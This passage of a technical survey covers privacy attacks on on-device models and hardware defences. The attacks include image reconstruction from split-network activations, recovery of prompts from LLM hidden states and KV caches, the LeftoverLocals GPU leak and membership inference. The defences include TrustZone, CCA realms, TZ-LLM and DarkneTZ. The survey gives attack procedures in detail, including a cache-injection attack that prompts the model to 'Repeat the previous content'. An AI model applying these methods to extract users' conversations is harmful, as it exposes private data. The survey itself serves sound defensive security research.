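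Dong, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, showed that it often could. Their attacker knows the weights of the layers on the phone but has no real photographs to train a decoder with. The attack, called divide-and-conquer inversion, works as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 synthetic images. Many image networks store the average and variance of each layer's activations from training, and the attacker adjusts random images until their activations match those statistics.
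2. Train a small network to undo only the first layer or block of layers.
3. Train another to undo the next block, then adjust all the networks trained so far together, so that small errors do not build up.
4. Run each reconstruction back through the target model during training and penalise any difference from the original image's activations.
5. Repeat until the chain of small networks reaches the exposed layer.

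The attack produced recognisable images from the activations after 42 convolutional layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Dong, Yin and colleagues measured reconstruction quality on a different network, RepVGG-A0. Images reconstructed from the activations after 21 of its 22 convolutional blocks had a PSNR of 18.83 and an LPIPS of 0.443.

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares two images pixel by pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it is

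$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

so higher is better. The mean squared error was 0.013, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 11% of the range from black to white. Ordinary photo compression usually scores above 30, so these were rough likenesses. The best competing method without real data scored 10.93, a typical error of about 28%.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs two images through a trained network and compares their internal features. The score is 0 for identical images and rises as they look less alike. The attack scored 0.443 when trained on synthetic images and 0.430 when trained on 10,000 real photographs, so the lack of real data made little difference. The best competing method scored 0.602.

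Reconstruction quality fell with depth, but not steadily. PSNR dropped noticeably after the second layer, which shrinks the grid of activations, and improved again after the third. After five blocks, the reconstructions were still nearly perfect, down to the small knobs on an oscilloscope. Quality barely changed between the 8th and 16th blocks, but the final two layers reduced it sharply. After the 22nd block, a viewer could still tell what kind of object the picture showed, but after the final layer only the main colour remained.

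Adding random noise to the activations was a poor defence. At one noise level, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 20%, but the images were still clearly recognisable.

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that discards no information about its input until the final step, and it still performed well on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A network therefore does not have to discard information about a picture before the final step in order to classify it, and a designer cannot assume that it has.

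### Does a hidden state identify the prompt?

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of activations called a hidden state. Many of the steps that compute it can turn different inputs into the same output, so researchers often assumed that some of the information in the prompt was lost.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for standard language models, the map from a prompt to the hidden state of its last token is injective with probability one. Injective, or one-to-one, means that different prompts always give different hidden states.

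The proof treats the distance between two different prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is very smooth (real-analytic), so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights that has no volume, just as a line has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues constructed weights that give the two prompts different hidden states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same hidden state, and the researchers showed that ordinary training steps cannot move the weights into the set where this happens. There are finitely many prompts below a fixed length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

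The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, while real models round their numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues checked about 5 billion pairs of prompts on several models and found no collisions, even after rounding the weights of some models to 4 bits. Rounding the activations can matter more. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions with 8-bit activations but a modest number with 4-bit ones, mostly in deeper layers. A few collisions would give weak protection by leaving an attacker unable to tell some prompts apart.

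A one-to-one map can still be hard to reverse. Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last hidden state alone. Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses the hidden states at every position in one layer and tests tokens one at a time, using gradients to decide which to try first.

On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. On 4-bit versions of two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts perfectly while testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. If that rate held for the 100-token example, the attacker would need about 10,000 trials instead of 5 million.

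For comparison, Nikolaou and colleagues ran a gradient-based search designed to find prompts with a similar effect, but it recovered none of the GPT-2 prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) helps to explain why such searches can fail. The map from inputs to outputs is one-to-one only for actual text. If the attacker allows arbitrary inputs, including embeddings that match no real token, very different inputs can produce nearly the same output.

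### Recovering long prompts from deep layers

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) made the search method work on much longer prompts. Searching directly for embeddings worked well in shallow layers. In deeper layers, the search stopped making progress because backpropagation multiplies the gradients at every layer, and they became very large.

They built each embedding from a fixed set of basic directions and searched for the right amount of each. For Llama-3-8B, this means finding about 4,000 numbers per token, compared with more than 120,000 if the attacker scores every token in the vocabulary. It also keeps the gradients stable.

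They tested both versions on 479 short prompts given to a 32-layer Llama-2 model. In the table, "exact" is the share of prompts recovered word for word. Token F1 measures the token overlap between the original and the reconstruction, up to a maximum of 100.

| Exposed layer | Search method | Exact | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embeddings | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | Embeddings | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| 8 | Basic directions | 48.2% | 82.6 |
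| 16 | Basic directions | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Basic directions | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 (last) | Basic directions | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Recovery gets worse with depth more because of the search than because of the hidden states, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that deeper hidden states still contain the information. The dip in F1 at layer 16 also suggests this, because the attack scored higher at layer 24, which cannot contain more information about the prompt than layer 16.

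The attack recovered a 4,112-token medical enquiry from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an F1 of 86.9. It recovered none of the longest prompts word for word, but an eavesdropper on a medical conversation would rarely need every word.

Dong, Meng and colleagues also considered an attacker without the model's weights. If the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the attacker can identify the public model from the activations and run the search on that model. Otherwise, the attacker can train a decoder, which reached an F1 of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

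More recently, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) tested gradient-based reconstruction on ten-token prompts and likewise recommends treating last-layer hidden states as being as sensitive as the original text.

### Reading a conversation from the KV cache

The KV cache is an attractive target because it holds a key and value for every token in every layer. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of reconstructing the input text from it. The attacker is a cloud provider that can read the cache and has the model's weights. An app that could read a phone's cache would have similar access if the phone ran an open-weight model.

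The inversion attack uses algebra to recover a layer's input from its keys. The layer computes each key by multiplying the token's values by a known weight matrix, then applying a known rotation that encodes the token's position. If the matrix is square and invertible, the attacker can undo both steps. In the first layer, this gives the token's embedding, which identifies the token. In deeper layers, it gives only a hidden state, which is harder to turn back into text. Most newer models compress their keys into fewer numbers, which usually leaves no unique solution.

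The collision attack recovers the input one token at a time. The attacker runs candidate tokens through a local copy of the model, in batches of 256, and compares the resulting cache entries with the stolen one. The distances for wrong tokens roughly follow a bell curve. When a candidate's distance is more than three standard deviations below its batch's average, the attacker accepts it and moves on to the next token. Testing the most probable tokens first saves time. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, searching only the most probable eighth of the vocabulary kept 96.1% of the accuracy and cut the average time per layer from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds.

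This threshold has only a 0.13% chance of accepting each wrong candidate, but if the correct token is the 64th candidate tested, the attacker has about an 8% chance of stopping too early. A mistake also corrupts the context for every later token. Luo and colleagues therefore tried a stronger version, in which the attacker first feeds known text to the model and uses the results to set a better threshold.

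In the injection attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into their own copy of the model, adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content", and lets the model answer. The attacker doesn't have to calculate anything, but needs the cache from every layer, while the collision attack needs it from only one.

Luo and colleagues ran the attacks on 1,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much wording the original and reconstructed texts share in the same order. A score of 1 means a complete match. Where there are three scores, they are for the first, middle and last layers.

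| Model attacked | Inversion, first layer | Collision | Collision with calibrated threshold | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.56 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.36 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.29 |
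| Fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, using the public model's weights | 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.23 / 0.41 | 0.87 / 0.12 / 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, using LLaMA-7B's weights | 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.02 |

The attacker recovered almost everything from any layer tested when they had the target model's weights and a calibrated threshold, but almost nothing when they used the weights of a separately trained model.

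The results for the fine-tuned model fall in between. Luo and colleagues describe the attack on it as highly effective, but that description fits the first layer better than the others. In the middle layer, calibration made the reconstruction worse, apparently because the correct token was often much further down the list than the attacker had assumed. Fine-tuning a public model would therefore give a phone maker some protection, but not much in the early layers.

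All of these scores are for an unprotected cache. The same paper also proposes a defence, KV-Cloak.

### Has anyone done this on real hardware?

In these experiments, the attacker already has the activations. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found one way to obtain them from a real GPU, through a flaw called LeftoverLocals. Some GPUs did not clear local memory, a small, fast working area, when one program finished and another began, so the second program could read whatever the first had left behind. It needed no special privileges, only the ability to run computations on the GPU.

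They demonstrated the problem on a desktop computer with a large AMD graphics card, running an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The card leaked about 5.5 MB each time the model ran a GPU program, or 181 MB per query. The leaked data included enough of the weights to identify the model, so an attacker could download a complete copy. It also included the full input to the last layer, which was only 4 KB. Multiplying this input by the last layer's public weights gave the next token of the model's reply.

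The attacker could therefore follow the reply as the model generated it, though some words in the recovered text were missing, repeated or wrong. The demonstration recovered the model's reply, not the user's prompt, but a reply often reveals what the user asked. Sorensen and Khlaaf also simplified their task by replacing one of the program's multiplication routines with a more standard version that kept the whole input in local memory.

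They tested 11 devices from seven makers. The table shows the position on February 1, 2024.

| GPU maker | Where the leak appeared | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, third-generation iPad Air, M2 MacBook Air | A17 and M3 chips fixed; the iPad appeared fixed; the MacBook still leaked |
| AMD | Two desktop graphics cards and one processor with built-in graphics | None yet; AMD was investigating |
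| Qualcomm | Phones with Snapdragon 835 and Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 chips | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Some devices, according to Google; not the one tested | Fixed in a December 2023 driver release |

Nvidia and Arm said their GPUs were unaffected, and two tests on Intel hardware found no leak.

Phones were harder to attack than desktop computers. Sorensen and Khlaaf could not get a malicious app to use the GPU in the background while another app was in the foreground. The attack worked only when the two apps ran side by side or when the user switched quickly between them.

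Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the KV-Shield defence in *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference*. They report repeating the attack on a Xiaomi 12, a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip. This is the most direct evidence for phones, but they describe it in only one sentence, without naming the model they attacked, showing any recovered text or saying how often the attack succeeded.

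They also describe LeftoverLocals as a theft of the KV cache, and Belikov and Fedotov (2026) repeat this in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*. The original demonstration took the last layer's input, which is much smaller. By Yang and colleagues' figures, the cache of Qwen2-7B grows by 112 KiB per token, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens fills about 109 MiB. A phone GPU such as Qualcomm's Adreno 740 has eight compute units, each typically with 16 to 64 KB of local memory, for a total of at most about half a megabyte. An attacker would therefore have to collect many fragments of the cache and put them in order. This is easier with the collision attack, which needs only one layer of the cache, or 4 KiB per token for Qwen2-7B.

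Attackers can still reach the activations by other routes after LeftoverLocals is fixed. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who estimates one hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers, from physical measurements of the device. A small network turns this list into 48 vectors, and a language model takes these as input as if they were words and reconstructs the prompt. The attacker trains this decoder in advance by running public prompt datasets through a public copy of the model. The decoder recovers the prompt's meaning rather than its exact wording, but it needs the hidden state from only one position, while SIPIT needs the hidden states from all positions.

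### Why the two threats point to different layers

Information about the input can shrink but not grow as it moves through the network, because each layer works only with the previous layer's output. Anything an attacker could learn about a photograph from the tenth layer's activations, they could in principle also learn from the fifth's.

In membership inference, the attacker already has the photograph but doesn't know how training shaped the model. That information is stored in the weights. Each layer's activations depend on its own weights and those of the layers before it, so deeper activations can carry more traces of training, especially if the later layers have memorised details of particular records, as measurements by Mo and colleagues suggested.

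Suppose a phone maker runs RepVGG-A0 and puts its last convolutional block and final layer in the TEE. This hides the values that probably reveal the most about membership. But the normal world still computes the first 21 blocks, and an attacker can reconstruct a recognisable photograph from the 21st block's output and a nearly perfect one from the fifth's. Putting the first five blocks in the TEE instead would still expose the fifth block's output, because the rest of the network needs it outside the TEE. The earliest exposed activations limit how much of the input an attacker can recover, so the designer would have to hide almost the whole network, and the final layers would still be exposed to membership inference.

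For language models, depth protects the input even less. The calibrated collision attack worked almost perfectly on the first, middle and last layers, so hiding the early layers achieves little if an attacker can read one later layer's complete cache. The last layer is also sensitive because its input reveals the model's reply. Belikov and Fedotov's design keeps the first few layers and the final layer entirely inside the TEE, and disguises the activations it sends out from the layers between them.

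## Why not run the whole model inside protected hardware?

If every layer runs inside the TEE, no activations reach the normal world, and the designer no longer has to choose between protecting the early layers and the late ones. The phone's owner cannot read the weights or use them to compute gradients, and a malicious app that reads leftover GPU memory finds nothing from the model. The attacker sees only the output, which the TEE can reduce to a label. Zhang and colleagues treat this full shielding as the most protection that layer isolation can offer.

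Full shielding still leaves two gaps. Labels can reveal membership, as the simplest attack showed. And an ordinary app has to pass the photograph to the TEE and display the answer, so a compromised operating system can read either one. But most designers have rejected full shielding because it uses too much memory and is too slow.

### How much fits?

TrustZone protects memory by marking contiguous regions of it as secure, typically no more than eight. Device makers usually set these regions at startup, and they keep them small because ordinary apps cannot use secure memory. A few megabytes are enough for jobs such as managing encryption keys. Yang and colleagues list four chips and boards with 15 MiB (Raspberry Pi 3) to 32 MiB (Rockchip's RK3399) of secure memory, or 0.5% to 1.5% of each device's total.

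The small ten-class network would fit easily, since its 312,860 weights and biases take up about 1.2 MiB at four bytes each. MobileNetV2, an image classifier designed for phones, would not fit, even though its 3.5 million weights take up only 13 MiB. Running it also requires memory for activations and other working data, and Yang and colleagues give its peak memory use as 74.9 MiB.

Language models are far larger, and their KV caches grow with every token. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. At four bytes per number, one token needs

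$$2 \times 32 \times 128 \times 32 \times 4 = 1{,}048{,}576\ \text{bytes} = 1\ \text{MiB}$$

A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore needs about 1 GiB for the cache alone. A TEE with 32 MiB would be full after 32 tokens, or a couple of sentences, even if the weights took no space. Qwen2-7B's cache is about a ninth of the size, mainly because it stores 4 sets of keys and values per layer instead of 32. Even so, 1,000 tokens need more than three times the largest secure memory on the list. Storing each number in two bytes would halve these requirements.

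### Feeding the model through in pieces

A model too large to fit in the TEE all at once can still run entirely inside it if it is loaded one piece at a time. *Confidential Execution of Deep Learning Inference at the Untrusted Edge* (Islam, Zamani and colleagues, 2023) presents T-Slices, a system that takes this approach. According to Yang and colleagues, T-Slices divides the model into slices that fit in TrustZone's memory, without changing the model.

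Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE*, built a simple version that loads whole layers. OP-TEE is an open-source operating system for TrustZone, and on their Raspberry Pi 3 it allowed a program about 30 MB. Inference works as follows:

1. The normal world stores every layer in encrypted form.
2. The TEE copies one layer, or a small group, into secure memory and decrypts it.
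3. The TEE computes that layer's activations and keeps them as input for the next layer.
4. The next layer replaces the old one in secure memory, and the process repeats until the output is ready.

Liu and colleagues found that the TEE itself added little overhead, but that loading the network in pieces slowed the computation significantly and reduced typical memory use only slightly.

Slicing also works poorly for language models, because generating each new token requires all the weights again, plus the cached keys and values of every earlier token. If the cache does not fit in the TEE, it also has to pass through in encrypted pieces. For LLaMA2-7B, that means moving about 1 GiB of cache for each new token once the conversation reaches 1,000 tokens.

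Decrypting the weights alone would be slow. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that decrypting the 8 GB of weights in a compressed Llama-3-8B took 0.9 seconds on a development board with a recent Arm processor. A TEE that had to repeat this for every token could produce little more than one token per second, even without counting the time spent on arithmetic.

### The missing accelerator

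Zhang and colleagues report that full shielding can make a model up to 50 times slower, citing Slalom, a 2018 paper. Recent measurements on Arm boards show smaller but still large slowdowns. In *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B took 30.06 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on the CPU inside TrustZone. This was about 15 times as long as the 1.94 seconds it took outside TrustZone on the board's neural processing unit (NPU), a processor built for neural-network arithmetic. The slowdown would be larger on a phone with a faster NPU.

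The slowdown mainly affects reading the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that an NPU read a prompt 12.5 times as fast as the CPU but generated the reply only 1.3 times as fast, because producing one token at a time leaves much of the NPU idle. A user of a fully shielded assistant would therefore notice the delay mostly while waiting for the first word, which took the CPU 164 seconds to produce with a 512-token prompt.

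### Bringing the accelerator inside

TrustZone's small memory is a configuration setting, not a hardware limit, so Wang and colleagues enlarged it. Their system, TZ-LLM, ran an 8-billion-parameter model inside TrustZone, with access to the NPU, on a board with 16 GB of memory.

TZ-LLM takes memory from the normal world when a request arrives and can return it afterwards. TrustZone needs an unbroken block of memory, so the operating system first has to move other programs' data out of the way. The TEE then has to load and decrypt the model. In a naive implementation, these steps and starting the software added 11.6 seconds to the wait for the first token. TZ-LLM avoids much of this delay by preparing later layers while the NPU computes earlier ones.

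The NPU also has to switch safely between the two worlds. The ordinary driver still schedules the NPU's jobs, but a small driver in the TEE takes over for each protected job. It blocks the normal world's access to the NPU, waits for any unprotected job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read secure memory.

On average, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected system that also loaded the model from storage, depending on the model and benchmark. It then generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Wang and colleagues report larger overheads, of 2.5 to 3.7 times, on a benchmark with short prompts when the unprotected model is already in memory, although keeping part of the model in secure memory between requests reduces them.

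Wu and colleagues avoided the need for a contiguous block of memory by using a small trusted program that runs beneath the operating system and can hide individual pages of memory from it. Allocating 8 GB took 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44, and generating text was 3% slower on average than without protection.

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the model in a protected virtual machine instead of TrustZone and gives that machine direct control of the NPU. In its best result, an object detector ran 1.36% faster than the unprotected version, because *ASGARD* also reduced the number of exits from the virtual machine from 13 to 2.

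These results greatly weaken the argument that full shielding is too slow. However, all three groups used development boards and changed software that runs with more privileges than any app. A phone maker could make similar changes, but the developer of a skin-cancer app could not make them on a customer's phone.

### Arm's protected realms

Arm has designed a more flexible replacement for this kind of workaround, the Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA), which adds protected virtual machines called realms. The normal world's hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, still controls how much memory and processor time a realm receives, but the hardware stops it from reading the realm's memory. A realm and TrustZone's secure world cannot read each other's memory either.

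Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, tested how this would work for neural networks. In their design, the phone creates a realm from a public software image that a trusted third party has checked. The realm sends the model's owner an attestation report, which is hardware-backed evidence of the software the realm started with. If the report is correct, the owner sends the model over an encrypted connection. Apps then submit inputs and collect outputs through shared files.

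In tests on eight models, from a 9 MB image classifier to the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, a realm executed 17% to 22% more instructions than an ordinary virtual machine, mostly because interrupts have to pass through an extra layer of software.

No CCA hardware existed at the time, so Abdollahi and colleagues used Arm's simulator, which models instructions accurately but not the timing of caches and memory. They describe the results as a first approximation. Both virtual machines ran on a simulated CPU, and support for attaching a GPU or NPU to a realm was still planned, so the 22% figure excludes what may be the largest source of overhead on a phone.

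To estimate the privacy benefit, they compared a white-box membership attack, which is possible when the model runs outside a realm, with a label-only attack, the only kind possible when it runs inside. They did not try to break into a realm. The table gives the attacks' success rates when the attacker's shadow data set was as large as the target's training set and when it was one-eighth that size. CelebA is a set of photographs of celebrities' faces.

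| Model and data | Full-size shadow data: outside | Full-size: inside | One-eighth: outside | One-eighth: inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 68.9% | 57.3% | 67.9% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 84.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% | 50.0% |
| AlexNet, CelebA | 84.9% | 69.0% | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 70.0% | 68.9% | 66.4% | 68.9% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 91.9% | 85.8% | 87.9% | 80.9% |
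| ResNet18, CelebA | 84.1% | 81.4% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Across all 18 settings, including some with one-quarter of the data, the realm reduced the attack success rate by an average of 8.3 percentage points. The reduction was 12.4 points for AlexNet and 4.2 for ResNet18. Even with the model inside the realm, the label-only attack succeeded 85.8% of the time in one setting.

In three CIFAR-10 settings, the attack did better against the protected model. A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and use only the label, so hiding the weights cannot increase leakage. The white-box attack probably did worse because it has more to learn and had too little shadow data to learn it well. The average therefore probably understates how much a skilled white-box attacker would lose if the weights were hidden.

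### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the need for a TEE during the computation. It lets a program calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result, which only the holder of the key can read. The GPU could then process a user's message while the message and all activations stayed encrypted.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues timed one self-attention step for a single token on an Intel laptop processor. They used the size found in LLaMA2-7B, where each token is a list of 4,096 numbers.

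| Method | Time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computation (PyTorch) | 0.00018 s | – |
| Homomorphic encryption (TenSEAL) | 25.6 s | About 140,000 times |
| Homomorphic encryption (Concrete ML) | 866.8 s | About 4.8 million times |

LLaMA2-7B repeats this step in each of its 32 layers. One token would take almost 14 minutes with the faster library and nearly eight hours with the slower one, not counting the rest of each layer. Better software and special hardware could reduce these times, but an assistant would have to run several thousand times faster to hold a conversation.

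The method would also protect only one of the two groups at risk. The version that Yang and colleagues describe encrypts the user's messages but not the model, so the phone's owner could still read the weights and use them to test for membership. And the phone would probably still need a TEE to keep the decryption key safe.

### Does the TEE itself leak?

All of these hardware designs depend on the TEE keeping its contents secret. Wu, Wang, Moon, Abdollahi and their colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and most of them explicitly exclude side channels too. Excluding physical attacks matters most for the people in the training data, because an attacker who owns the phone can take it apart.

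Recent physical attacks have mostly targeted servers. Battering RAM and TEE.fail, both published in late 2025, use an inexpensive device placed between a server's processor and its memory modules to defeat the protections of Intel's and AMD's TEEs. That equipment would not fit most phones, because manufacturers solder the memory in place, often directly on top of the processor.

Phones have a different weakness because TrustZone does not encrypt memory. An attacker who can read the memory chips gets unencrypted data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves their system open to cold-boot attacks, in which someone reads data that remains in the chips after a restart or loss of power. They expect future hardware with memory encryption to solve the problem.

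Encryption may not be enough, though. Abdollahi and colleagues cite HyperTheft (2024) and CipherSteal (2025), which attack neural networks inside TEEs by tracking changes in encrypted memory. HyperTheft recovers weights and CipherSteal recovers inputs, so together they threaten both groups. Neither applies directly to TrustZone's unencrypted memory, but the designers of its successors will have to consider them.

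Power draw and similar physical signals are a more immediate concern for phones because a TEE does not hide them. The 2026 work on physical side channels described earlier starts from an estimate of a single hidden state, but it does not show that an attacker could get such an estimate from a phone's TEE.

Some leaks need no physical access. In TZ-LLM, the normal world can see how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each NPU job takes. Wang and colleagues say this may reveal the model's structure but not its weights.

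Bugs in the TEE's own software are another risk, and they clearly apply to phones. A 2020 survey by Cerdeira and colleagues, cited by Abdollahi and colleagues, found that attackers had repeatedly exploited serious flaws in TrustZone systems. Moving a whole model into the TEE can add to this risk because it brings in more code. For example, the standard driver for the NPU used by Wang and colleagues has an estimated 60,000 lines, including the parts of Linux it relies on. Wang and colleagues reduced the portion inside the TEE to about 1,000 lines.

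### What phones support in 2026

Phones have NPUs and GPUs, but ordinary developers cannot use them from inside a TEE. Wu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that existing mobile devices always leave the NPU in the normal world. The iPhone is an exception, since Apple's security documentation describes a secure mode of its Neural Engine that processes face data for Face ID. But Apple reserves that mode for its own functions, so an outside developer cannot run a skin-cancer classifier in it.

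Protected virtual machines may be the nearest alternative. ASGARD builds on pKVM, which is already part of Linux and runs these machines on Arm processors. Moon and colleagues reported in early 2025 that existing options for mobile devices protected only the CPU, lacked a complete way to attach an accelerator, or did not support older chips. Later that year, Wang and colleagues reported that phones did not yet have the hardware for confidential virtual machines, such as Arm's realms.

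A small classifier can run acceptably on a CPU inside a TEE if the phone maker provides enough secure memory. For a much larger model, a developer who wants the speed of a GPU or NPU has to leave part of the model in the normal world.

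## What does hiding only the last layers achieve?

A developer who cannot fit a whole model in the TEE must choose which layers to put inside. The last layers look like the best choice against membership inference, because they leak more than the others in most measurements. In 2020, Mo and colleagues built DarkneTZ to try this on Arm's TrustZone, and researchers have compared later designs with it.

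### One inference in DarkneTZ

The public code for DarkneTZ comes with a small classifier for handwritten digits. It has 11 layers, numbered 0 to 10, and the developer sets which of them run in the TEE. In the example, layers 0 to 3 run in the normal world and the rest in the TEE. A single prediction works as follows:

1. A program in the normal world loads the image, which has 28 by 28 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 2,352 numbers.
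2. Layer 0 turns these into 4,704 activations, and layers 1 to 3 reduce them to 294.
3. The program puts the 294 activations in shared memory and calls the TEE.
4. Inside the TEE, three fully connected layers turn the 294 numbers into 120, then 84, then ten, one for each digit.
5. The TEE converts the ten numbers into confidence scores, keeps the scores to itself and returns only the most likely digit.

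This division suits a slow TEE. The three fully connected layers hold about 97% of the model's 47,776 weights and biases but account for only about 8% of its multiplications, because the earlier convolutional layers reuse the same few weights across the image.

An attacker in the normal world can read the image, the weights and activations of layers 0 to 3, and the returned digit. The confidence scores and the loss, which depends on them, stay in the TEE. When the example trains a model, the training loss appears only in the TEE's log.

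### Did it stop the attack?

Mo and colleagues tested DarkneTZ with a white-box membership attack of the kind Nasr and colleagues developed. They measured the attack's precision, the share of the records it flags that really are members. Random guessing gives 50% on a test with equal numbers of members and non-members. For models trained on CIFAR-100, hiding the last layers reduced the attack's precision from 84.7% to 51.1% for AlexNet and from 88.3% to 50.6% for ResNet. Hiding the first layers instead barely helped.

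Backpropagation explains much of the difference, because it starts at the output and works backwards. For a classifier whose last layer is $L$, it begins by calculating how the loss depends on that layer's input:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a^{L-1}} = (w^{L})^{\top}(p - y)$$

Here $p$ is the list of confidence scores, and $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The gradients for all the earlier layers are calculated from this result. The attacker can supply $y$, but $w^{L}$ and $p$ are in the TEE, so hiding a single layer prevents the attacker from calculating exact gradients anywhere in the network.

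Hiding the first layers has no such effect. The attacker can feed a candidate record through the TEE, collect the activations it outputs, and compute everything after that point in the normal world, including the loss and the later layers' gradients.

Fine-tuning on the device weakens the protection. If the exposed layers are also trained, the TEE has to send the normal world the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations it received. Hiding the last layer would otherwise keep this gradient from the attacker.

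The fall to 51.1% also overstates how much DarkneTZ protects the people in the training data. The AlexNet that Nasr and colleagues attacked correctly classified 99% of its training images and 44% of new ones. An attacker who guessed that every correctly classified image was a member would catch 99% of members and wrongly flag 44% of non-members, for a precision of 99 / (99 + 44), or 69%. This attack needs only the predicted label, which DarkneTZ returns. Mo and colleagues trained a different AlexNet, but if it overfitted as badly, this simple attack would have beaten the more sophisticated one they tested.

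The label-only attack by Abdollahi and colleagues was 76.0% accurate against a fully hidden AlexNet, and hiding one layer cannot leak less than hiding all of them. The 51.1% is therefore best read as the success rate of one attack that made poor use of the exposed layers. Zhang and colleagues have since shown that attackers do much better when they fill in the missing layer from a public model.

### A cost of 3%, 10% or ten times?

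Hiding the last layer added about 3% to CPU time. The abstract of the DarkneTZ paper also gives a figure of up to 10% for a fully used TEE, but that applies to training. For a one-off inference with the most layers hidden, Mo and colleagues report up to ten times the CPU time.

The two figures are compatible because much of the overhead comes from starting up. According to *Trusted Applications*, part of the documentation for OP-TEE, the system DarkneTZ uses, a protected program normally stays in ordinary storage until software in the normal world requests it. OP-TEE then checks its signature and loads it into secure memory. The program must then load and decrypt the hidden layers' weights before it can compute anything.

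Suppose that start-up takes 0.9 seconds and that one inference takes 0.1 seconds, inside or outside the TEE. The first photograph then takes 1.0 second with protection, ten times as long as without it. If the program processes 99 more, the average over all 100 is 0.109 seconds, an overhead of 9%. Training also starts once and then runs the same layers thousands of times, so start-up adds little time to each run.

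More recent measurements separate the two parts. Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, ran encrypted programs of 1 to 10 MiB under OP-TEE on an Nvidia development board. Decryption time grew in proportion to the program's size, while the other start-up steps took about the same time at every size. Once a program was running, the TEE slowed it only slightly. MobileNetV2 took 5.6% longer inside the TEE than outside, and a set of general numerical calculations took 2.6% longer.

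For these timings, Vandenberghe and colleagues used already decrypted programs and skipped the signature check, so the percentages exclude start-up. Both runs in each comparison used a CPU, so the percentages also exclude the speed lost on a phone that would otherwise run the hidden layers on its GPU.

A developer can avoid repeating the start-up every time. OP-TEE has a "keep alive" setting that leaves a protected program loaded after its last user disconnects, until the TEE restarts. But the program then keeps occupying secure memory that other protected programs may need. DarkneTZ reserves 11 MiB by default, on devices where the typical maximum is 16 MiB.

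The overhead therefore depends on how people use the app. A camera that classifies every frame starts the protected program once, so the startup time is soon spread over many frames. Someone who opens a skin-cancer app once a month to check one mole waits for the full startup each time, although even a tenfold increase in running time may be tolerable if the original model took only a fraction of a second.

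The public code leaves encryption of the hidden layers switched off, on the grounds that the code is only for simulation. A real product would have to turn encryption on, or an attacker could copy the hidden weights from storage before they reached the TEE. This would add some work at start-up.

### Fitting three layers into 16 MB

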